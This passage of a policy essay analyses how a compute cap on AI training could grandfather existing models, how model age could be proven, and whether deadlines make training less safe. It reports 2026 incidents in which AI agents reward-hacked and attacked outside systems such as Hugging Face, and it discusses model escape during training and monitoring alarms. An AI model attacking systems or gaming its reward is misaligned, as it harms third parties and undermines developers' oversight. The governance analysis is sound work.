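| 10²⁴ | 10% | 3.3×10²³ | 3 times |
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 3.3×10²⁴ | 33 times |
| 5×10²⁶ | 0.02% | 1.7×10²⁶ | 1,700 times |
| 10²⁷ | 0.01% | 3.3×10²⁶ | 3,300 times |

The two rules have different purposes. The European guideline determines who must document a model and manage its risks, but it doesn't forbid any training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which spares small companies a lot of paperwork. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

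The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. That is fair to companies with large models, but under a cap it would reward developers for rushing to finish larger runs before the cutoff. A developer that finished a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in time would also gain the right to add 3.3×10²⁶ FLOP later, more than three times what a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a rival for an entire model. A fixed limit on further training would avoid this because the allowance would not grow with the size of the original run.

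The EU's rule for original developers would suit a compute cap even less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, preliminary guidelines would have treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than 3×10²¹ FLOP. The final version dropped this threshold. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, explains that whatever the original developer does after the first large training run now counts as part of the same model. This definition keeps the developer responsible for later changes under European law, but in a cap that exempted older models, it would let a developer train its exempt model without limit and keep the exemption.

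The European rules offer one useful example of temporary grandfathering. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A cap could similarly let owners use their older models for only two years, which would leave them less time to profit from any improvements.

### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can transfer much of the older model's ability with relatively little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in the same mathematics competition. A model of the same size solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

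If a model that is exempt from a cap is distilled into a new model, governments have to decide which limit applies to the new one. Under the definitions of Scher and colleagues, the distillation seems to fall under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the exempt model's parameters don't change. It is less clear whether the compute the exempt model uses to generate the training examples counts. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, and includes both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in a model's training compute. The European Commission also mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a model, and counts the provider's later development as part of the same model.

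Counting the examples would not fully solve the problem, because their value depends on both the quality of the model that wrote them and the compute it used. A stricter rule would treat a model trained mainly on an exempt model's outputs as a version of that model and apply the post-training limit. Governments would then have to define "mainly". Almost any new collection of web text contains some AI writing, and a developer may not know which model produced it. The draft treaty gives inspectors access to the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP, so they could at least ask where large sets of examples came from.

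A distilled model would still have to fit within the cap, so it would probably be weaker than the exempt original. But it could be better than anything a rival could train with the same compute, which makes owning the original more valuable.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or writing many answers and choosing the best. This changes none of the model's parameters, so a cap on training doesn't cover it. Scher and colleagues expressly exclude prompting and other methods that don't alter parameters from their definition of frontier training methods.

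This could be a large gap. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 2-trillion-parameter model in the example could write about 250 billion tokens with 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount that the draft allows for training a new model. Its owner could use that much every day without breaking the limit on training. A rival could use just as much to run a model trained within the limit, but that model would be weaker. Extra computation also has diminishing returns, and it may not help at all with a problem that a model can't understand.

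The boundary between use and training is hardest to draw in reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at problems. The draft's broad definition of a training run suggests that these attempts count. The definition is less clear when a developer later trains on answers the model wrote for customers. A treaty would have to state whether the computation used to produce those answers then counts as training compute.

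Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on training still needing a lot of compute, and that methods that make much better use of compute when a model is run would threaten it. They avoid broad limits on use because these would require more invasive monitoring, but they allow the treaty's technical body to restrict the speed of chips and the connections between them, mainly to distinguish permitted use from training. Limiting the number of chips that run each exempt model, suggested earlier as a way to prevent its spread, would also limit how much compute its owner could use on hard questions.

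### How a tight limit reduces the reward for rushing

Suppose the right to keep improving an exempt model doubles its value to $40 billion. At a 0.6 chance of a cap, the expected gain from hurrying is $24 billion. If hurrying costs $3 billion, governments would need a 0.875 chance of rollback to make the developer break even. If they forbid significant further training, the expected gain returns to $12 billion and the required chance of rollback to 0.75. A developer would still hurry if it expected no rollback and no backdated cutoff, but governments could stop it with a less credible threat of rollback.

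A tight limit on further training also shortens the rush, because a developer has to complete most of its post-training before the cap takes effect. In the earlier example, a developer with 500,000 H100s could fit three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP into a six-month gap. If each model then needs two months of post-training, only the first two would be ready in time. The third would finish its initial training about a week before the deadline, and the developer could legally do little more to make it useful.

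The main drawback of limiting further training is that owners sometimes need it to make a model safer. A limit of 10²³ FLOP allows many small corrections, and the draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably may also make it more reliable at other tasks, so owners would have an incentive to describe improvements as safety work. Governments could require tests before and after each larger run and reject a new version that is much more capable.

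Developers decide whether to hurry based on the rules they expect, so governments have to publish the limit on further training when they announce the cap. If governments leave the limit for later negotiations, developers can hope for a generous allowance, and those with exempt models will lobby for one.

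## Proving when a model was trained

Every cutoff date gives some developers a reason to lie about a model's age. If only models finished by 1 March 2028 are exempt, a developer that finished one in May could keep a product worth billions by claiming it was finished in February. Sometimes the incentive is to make an old model look new. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model but only 10²³ for further training of a model older than the treaty. The articles that set these limits include no method for proving a model's age.

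The draft also leaves a period in which a false claim about a model's age would be hard to catch. States have 120 days to register their chips. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that inspectors had not yet reached could perform about 4×10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and its owner could pass the result off as an older model. Scher and colleagues mention a quicker alternative, in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days. The same cluster could perform 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, which is still 34 times the limit for a new model.

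### What a fingerprint proves

A model is a file of numbers, and its owner can easily change the date a computer shows for it. But the owner can use a hash function to help prove that the file existed by a certain day. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 64 characters long. The code identifies the file, because changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

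A developer can send this fingerprint to an outside body, which records when it arrived. If the developer later shows the file to inspectors, they recalculate the fingerprint, and a match proves that the file existed by the recorded time. The developer can keep the model secret until the inspection, because nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.

A fingerprint registered in May shows that the model existed by May, but the model could be years older. The weights alone can't prove that a model did not exist earlier, so inspectors may be unable to refute a developer's claim that a model it never registered dates from 2027. Governments can avoid this problem by making the owner prove the model's age.

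### A register that closes on the cutoff date

Suppose the United States and China agree to exempt models that exist on a certain date. Before then, each developer calculates the fingerprint of every model it wants to keep. It files the fingerprints with both governments, along with the compute and dates of each training run. On the cutoff date, the governments close the register, compare their lists and sign identical copies, so that neither can secretly add a model later. If inspectors find a model above the cap in 2030, they calculate its fingerprint and look for it on the list. A model that isn't listed counts as new, even if its owner claims it is older.

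| File that inspectors find in 2030 | Fingerprint on the list? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a registered model | Yes | Exempt |
| Registered model, compressed to run on fewer chips | No | New, unless the owner can link it to the original |
| Registered model after further training | No | New, unless the owner can link it to the original |
| Old model whose owner never registered it | No | New |
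| Model trained after the cutoff | No | New |

Inspectors could not use the register alone to tell the last four files apart. Owners would therefore have to submit a fingerprint for each later version of a model and show how they made it from the registered one. An owner who forgot to register an old model would lose it, which is harsh, but an exception for forgetful owners would bring back the original problem.

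The register could be short, since only dozens of models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments could register those with published weights themselves by downloading them.

Developers can't register models by a cutoff on or before the announcement date if no register exists yet. Governments could open one earlier for another purpose, such as settling disputes over stolen models. They could also accept fingerprints during a short grace period after the cutoff. In one week, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.4% of a 10²⁷ cap but 24 times a 10²⁴ cap. A grace period is therefore safer under a high cap, although a developer could still use it to finish a run that was nearly complete.

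### How developers could abuse the register

Fingerprints cost almost nothing, so a developer could register thousands on the last day, including every checkpoint of every run, and decide years later which ones to use. It couldn't exempt models it had yet to train, because it couldn't make a later model match an earlier fingerprint. Governments could charge for each entry, limit the number per developer, or ask to see a random sample of the files. If a developer had misdescribed a tenth of its entries, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

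A developer could also register a model that it had barely started to train. The finished model would have a different fingerprint, so this would be useful only if the rules allowed a lot of further training on registered models.

A fingerprint also can't confirm how much compute the developer used. Inspectors who open the file can count the model's parameters, but they can't see how much data it was trained on. A file with 3 trillion parameters might come from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP or from one that stopped after a day. If governments allowed further training in proportion to the original run, as the European one-third guideline would, developers would have a reason to overstate the compute used in that run. Inspectors would need records of the training itself to check the figure.

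### What training records can add

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a record to help the real owner of a stolen model prove ownership. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and notes which data it used between them. A verifier can later load one checkpoint, repeat the training steps that followed it and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. Jia and colleagues argue that faking the record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

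But the record shows only that somebody did the work, not when. A developer that trained a model in 2030 would have a genuine record of the training and could date it 2028. The record helps prove the model's age only if the developer registered the record's fingerprint at the time. Jia and colleagues suggest timestamping the proof or publishing it in a public ledger, which stops anyone else from claiming to have published it first.

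The method would require a lot of storage and computation at the scale of a compute cap. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have about 2.9 trillion parameters, which take up 5.8 terabytes at two bytes each. Saving a checkpoint every six hours for 290 days would fill 6.7 petabytes, which a company with 100,000 chips could afford. Repeating one six-hour segment would take about 8.6×10²³ FLOP, more than eight times what the draft treaty allows for further training of an older model, so inspectors would need special permission from the draft's technical body to run this check themselves.

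Inspectors also can't repeat much of a large run. If a developer faked 5% of the segments, checking ten at random would give inspectors only a 40% chance of finding a fake. Jia and colleagues therefore check the segments in which the parameters changed most, where they expect fakes to be easier to spot.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the harder problem of catching a cheat who is willing to use more computation than the original training took, as a government hiding a run might be. They point out that a developer who can choose any starting point can easily fake a record by claiming that the model began with its final weights. Their solution is to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the data itself. Changing even one bit of the data changes both, so the developer can't work backwards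 from the finished model to design a false history.

They also found a test that needs little compute and works on every segment. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the data the developer claims to have used immediately before it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, that would take 100,000 H100s about four days. The verifier would still have to repeat the training for any suspicious segments.

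Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That took roughly 150 million times less compute than a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The effect grew stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. The tests caught several known kinds of fraud, including a record that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. They would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. A serious gap for models like R1-Zero is that the tests don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order beforehand.

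A small addition to this method could prove that a model is new. Governments could publish an unpredictable number every day and require developers to use that day's number when they calculate the starting weights. A training run that used the number could not have begun before it was published. The owner of an old model could then claim the larger allowance for new models only by faking the whole training record, because the model's original starting weights would not match a recent number.

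These methods are not ready for a dispute between rival governments. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling up proof-of-learning and protecting it against deliberate fraud as unsolved problems. Still, of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include repeated runs.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the verifier needs the training data, the code and the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking large training runs, predicts that developers will refuse to hand these over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible solution, which is to repeat parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust. The two sides would first have to build the data centre and equip it with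 hardware that can reproduce the original training. The right chips might be hard to find for a model trained ten years earlier.

### Evidence from data centres and staff

A developer that claims to have trained a model in 2028 must have had enough chips that year to do it. A company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If it registers three models of 10²⁷ FLOP and claims to have trained them all in 2028, at least two of the claims are false, unless it rented chips elsewhere. Delivery records and electricity bills are useful for checking such claims because other companies hold copies.

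*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more precise methods for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Chips could log their own work, and attached devices could record the data the chips exchange or the power they use. Inspectors would then check whether the declared training accounts for all of a data centre's activity. If it does, the owner had no spare capacity for a secret run after the cutoff.

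These methods work only if the equipment was in place during training. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack, and that developers could probably get around the technical checks without much more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to five years for one type of monitoring device. If the cutoff comes before the equipment is ready, governments will have to rely on ordinary business records for the months just before it, which matter most.

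Another way to establish when a model was trained is to ask the staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. A large run involves many engineers, who would know roughly when it finished. How well this works depends on how many of them know about the lie and how loyal they are, which is hard to judge in advance.

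All of these checks are weaker for chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Most of the remaining 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners, but 100,000 hidden chips would be only about 2% of that remainder.

### What a model knows about later events

If a model can describe an earthquake in detail, its developer must have trained it after the earthquake or given it the news some other way. Knowledge of events after the cutoff is therefore good evidence that a model is too new to qualify, though a lack of that knowledge does little to show that a model is old.

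In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's knowledge cutoff can be more than a century earlier than its training date. They trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on historical text, carefully filtered by date, to give it a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar Polish project, also mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that date. A dishonest developer would have an easier job, because it could train on a copy of the web saved just before the cap took effect and lose only a few months of news.

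Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help much. When *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested xAI's Grok-4 on dated events, its knowledge seemed to end in late 2024, which matched the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked, the model gave November 2023. Developers also train models to decline questions about recent events, so a model may refuse to answer even when its training data covered those events.

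Inspectors with access to the weights could instead measure how well the model predicts text from different months. *Dated Data* (2024) did this with newspaper articles and found that models whose web data ended in early 2020 were worse at predicting articles published from about that time on. Inspectors could catch a careless developer this way, but the method dates the training data, which may be much older than the model.

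Public release is better evidence of when a model was trained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models may know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the strict upper limit on their knowledge. If thousands of people downloaded a model before the cap took effect, their copies prove it was trained by then. Customers who could use a model only through the developer's servers can confirm that a model with that name existed, but not that it had the same weights. A rush to train could produce many unreleased models, which have no outside users to confirm even that.

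### The American machine-gun register

The 1986 ban on new machine guns for private owners closed the federal register on 19 May of that year. ATF, the federal firearms agency, still approves transfers of guns that their owners registered in time. Legality depends on registration rather than the gun's age, so a machine gun that a soldier brought home in 1945 and never registered is illegal for his family to keep, even if they can prove when he got it.

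According to *FOPA 1986 Explained*, an article on the gun website We Like Shooting, President Reagan signed the law on the cutoff date itself, which left no time to register guns once the law was certain. But the House of Representatives had approved the ban on 10 April, so gun makers had 39 days' warning. It is unclear how many extra guns they registered in those weeks, though they had a reason to register more. The website claims that an M16 rifle that once cost $1,800 now sells for more than $30,000, a large rise even after inflation, though this is not an official figure.

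Makers could also register parts instead of complete guns. Federal law treats a machine gun's receiver, its central part, as a machine gun, and does the same for parts designed to convert other guns into machine guns. A maker could register one of these parts before the deadline and build the rest of the gun later, much as a developer could register an early checkpoint and continue training.

Registering a gun takes more effort than lodging a model's fingerprint. ATF has charged individuals $200 to make a registered weapon and required their photographs and personal fingerprints. A similar charge would be too small to matter to an AI company, so governments would need to charge much more or limit the number of entries. However, nobody can attach a registered fingerprint to a different model, the way a criminal can stamp a registered serial number on a different gun.

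### How scientists date ivory

Ivory sellers, like model owners, may need to prove that what they have predates a rule. The wildlife treaty CITES lets a country exempt an item from the treaty's normal trade rules if officials are satisfied that it was acquired before the treaty covered the species. Old and new tusks can look alike, but scientists can tell them apart by measuring radioactive carbon. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere sharply raised the level of this carbon in the air. The level peaked in the early 1960s and has fallen since. Elephants take in the carbon through the plants they eat, so the level in the newest part of a tusk shows when the animal died, usually to within a year or two.

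*14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles* (Cerling, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on ivory from four large seizures made from 2017 to 2019. In three of them, the typical elephant had died less than three years before the seizure, and none had died more than ten years before. In the fourth, from Uganda, nine of the 11 samples came from elephants that had died between 1985 and 1988. Some tusks in that shipment carried official marks from a stockpile that Burundi's government had sealed in locked containers in 1989.

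A CITES representative catalogued those 84 tons in 1989, partly to find out whether the ivory was old. The official conclusion was that most of it was. The radiocarbon dates suggest that a significant part may have come from elephants killed only one to four years earlier. Nine samples can't establish how much, but they cast doubt on that conclusion, which nobody could test as precisely at the time.

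The marks on the tusks reliably showed which ones were in the stockpile in 1989, and a fingerprint would likewise show which models existed on the cutoff date. The officials were wrong about something the marks could not show. A register of models would have the same weakness if governments accepted each developer's stated compute without checking its training records while they still existed. Governments could not correct such a mistake 30 years later, because models contain nothing like radioactive carbon.

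## Whether a deadline makes training less safe

A developer working towards a cutoff has a fixed number of days, so each day it spends repairing a badly behaved model or closing a security hole leaves one less day for training. Without a cutoff, the same work would only delay the model.

Suppose a developer has six months' notice and plans to spend four on the initial run and two on post-training. If it pauses the initial run for two weeks to fix a fault but still spends two months on post-training, that run loses about 11% of its compute. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, rivals training within the cap would catch up about six weeks sooner. The developer could shorten post-training instead, but that is when developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

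The cap also makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer that finds a deep flaw after the deadline can't train a replacement above the limit, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues it could only slightly retrain the existing model. It would have to withdraw the model or rely on safeguards outside the model, like the filter Anthropic added to Fable 5. A filter can block known kinds of misuse, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do when it works on its own.

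A deadline should limit testing less than it limits repairs. A cap on training doesn't forbid testing, so a developer could finish training on the last day and then test the model for months before releasing it. The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban releases after the deadline, so testing would have to be finished by then too.

### A race with a finishing date

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

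A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

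s = μ / (en)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. If capability varies widely between teams (a high μ), they gain less by cutting precautions and so take more of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

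| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Governments that require advance notice of large training runs might therefore keep those notices from other developers.

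The model has no deadline. Adding one changes the contest, because every developer that finishes in time can qualify, however well the others do. Suppose a team needs a score (capability minus safety) of at least T to finish in time, and gets a payoff of 1 − e if it misses the cutoff. Let T be 1 and e be 0.5. A team with a capability of 2 can qualify with full precautions. A team at 1.7 has to cut its safety to 0.7, and it will, because a 70% chance of success is better than the 0.5 it gets by missing the cutoff. A team at 1.4 would have to cut its safety to 0.4, so it stays out. But if the cap made exempt models so valuable that e rose to 0.8, that team would enter and accept a 60% chance of disaster.

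On this reasoning, the most dangerous developers are those that can barely meet the deadline. Longer notice lowers T and lets more of them finish safely, but it also produces more exempt AI systems. A backdated cutoff makes T unreachable, so nobody gains by cutting precautions. The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that teams understand the risk of disaster and count it as their own loss, so a company that thinks its AI system is harmless would cut more precautions than the model predicts.

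### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Hardtack II was a single series of tests, which is too little evidence to settle whether haste causes accidents. Drug reviews provide hundreds of cases. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was originally 12 months and later ten, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

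In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, or if it left the market for safety reasons. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified warnings could change them noticeably.

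A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), found that for priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still waiting was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. The rate dropped sharply after the deadline. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed did not follow this pattern. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers neglected the final steps, such as writing the label and planning how to manage a drug's risks.

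Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) provide independent support in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that drug regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no rule requires it. Drugs approved at those times had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. Those approved in December did not seem more novel or harder to review. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, partly because popular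 drugs attract more of them. Cohen and colleagues also could not determine whether the harm to patients outweighed the benefit of earlier access.

Regulators clearly hurry before deadlines, and this probably makes some decisions worse, though nobody has settled by how much. This is only indirect evidence about AI training, because the FDA's deadline applied to its reviewers, and the companies had already developed the drugs. It would be much more relevant if governments exempted from the cap only models that had passed an official test by the cutoff, because the testers would then face the same kind of deadline as the FDA's reviewers.

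### Shorter tests and the incidents of 2026

AI developers have shortened some safety tests even when no cap was expected. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes an unnamed tester who called the change "reckless". Better tools might have sped up some tests, but probably not by that much.

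Competition doesn't always stop a company from delaying a release for safety tests. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company delayed the release for almost a week of extra tests, although rivals were about to release models and it was raising money, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites a Bloomberg report. The staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. The limited first release of GPT-5.6 also allowed time for safety evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, but the limited release was the US government's idea.

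*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, to explain the 2026 incidents in which their models attacked outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating. Neither company has blamed haste. Redwood Research, which examined the attack on Hugging Face for OpenAI, attributed it to agents seeking a higher score, not to a longer-term scheme. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the internet.

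Haste may still have contributed to the incidents. Afterward, both companies built tools to stop agents that misbehave, and Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The companies could have taken these precautions earlier if they had put them ahead of training. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". But Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as blaming the industry's culture, which is a broader complaint than lack of time.

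Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* notes that the two incidents OpenAI disclosed in July involved internal models the public had never been able to use. Careful testing between the deadline and release would therefore come too late to prevent similar accidents. Companies rushing to beat the deadline would have more such models in their data centres at once and less time to secure each one.

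### Pauses with no cutoff in sight

Developers also gave up training time in 2026. OpenAI paused only some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a further delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the initial training of its next model to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developer intends). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted this delay, and that the company will extend it if safety hasn't improved enough by January.

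Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's dates because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, makes this point, but it also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public. A false disclosure could have had legal consequences, so the article accepts that the company probably did delay something. Anthropic kept releasing finished models during the delay, which protected its current sales.

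If a cutoff had been approaching, as in the earlier six-month schedule, waiting six weeks would have cut the initial run by about a third and the model's lead by about 20 weeks. If a lead of 25 months is worth $20 billion, those 20 weeks are worth about $3.7 billion. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind the actual delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds also had to buy them. Investors might have reacted differently to a company about to miss its last chance to train a larger model.

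OpenAI would probably still have paused in some form after its agents broke into another company, because it faced pressure from its staff, the government and possibly the courts. But a deadline would have given it a reason to keep the pause short, or to exempt the one run that had to meet the deadline. Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary and preventive, which is the kind of caution a deadline would be most likely to eliminate.

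A lasting cap could also give developers more time for safety work, if the rush before it stopped short of critical levels of AI capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches those levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

### Safeguards during the gap

Governments could exempt only models that pass specified safety tests. To avoid the FDA's problem, they should require training to end by the cutoff but let testing finish later, with the model locked away until testing is done. A developer would then have no reason to cut testing short, and it would have more reason to fix known flaws before the cutoff because it could lose the exemption over them.

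The drawback is that somebody has to do the tests. A US order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other partners (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, 2026). If 15 models needed 30 days each, three teams would need five months. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of the tests and the independence of outside evaluators. Developers would also train their models to pass the tests, which wouldn't necessarily make them safe.

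Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators give a second review to some of those approved in busy periods before final approval. Governments could do the same with models finished in the last weeks before the cutoff. Developers would wait longer to learn whether they could use their models, and the testers would have even more work.

Governments could also limit the compute of each exempt run instead of its end date. A developer that registered a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before the cutoff and had an extra year to complete it could pause for six weeks without losing any compute. However, governments would have to measure each run reliably, and some very large models would appear months after the cap was supposed to have stopped them. Adding days to the deadline for each pause would be easier, but a developer could invent a fault to gain time to install more chips.

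None of this protects against a model that escapes during training, so governments would also need evaluators and alarms inside the companies. OpenAI has promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, found no named partner or terms of access. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's new monitoring system pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Governments could require a similar system for every large run during the gap. At the rental prices used earlier, pausing 500,000 chips would cost $0.75 million to $1.5 million an hour. A developer short of time would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive, so the outside evaluators should control its settings.
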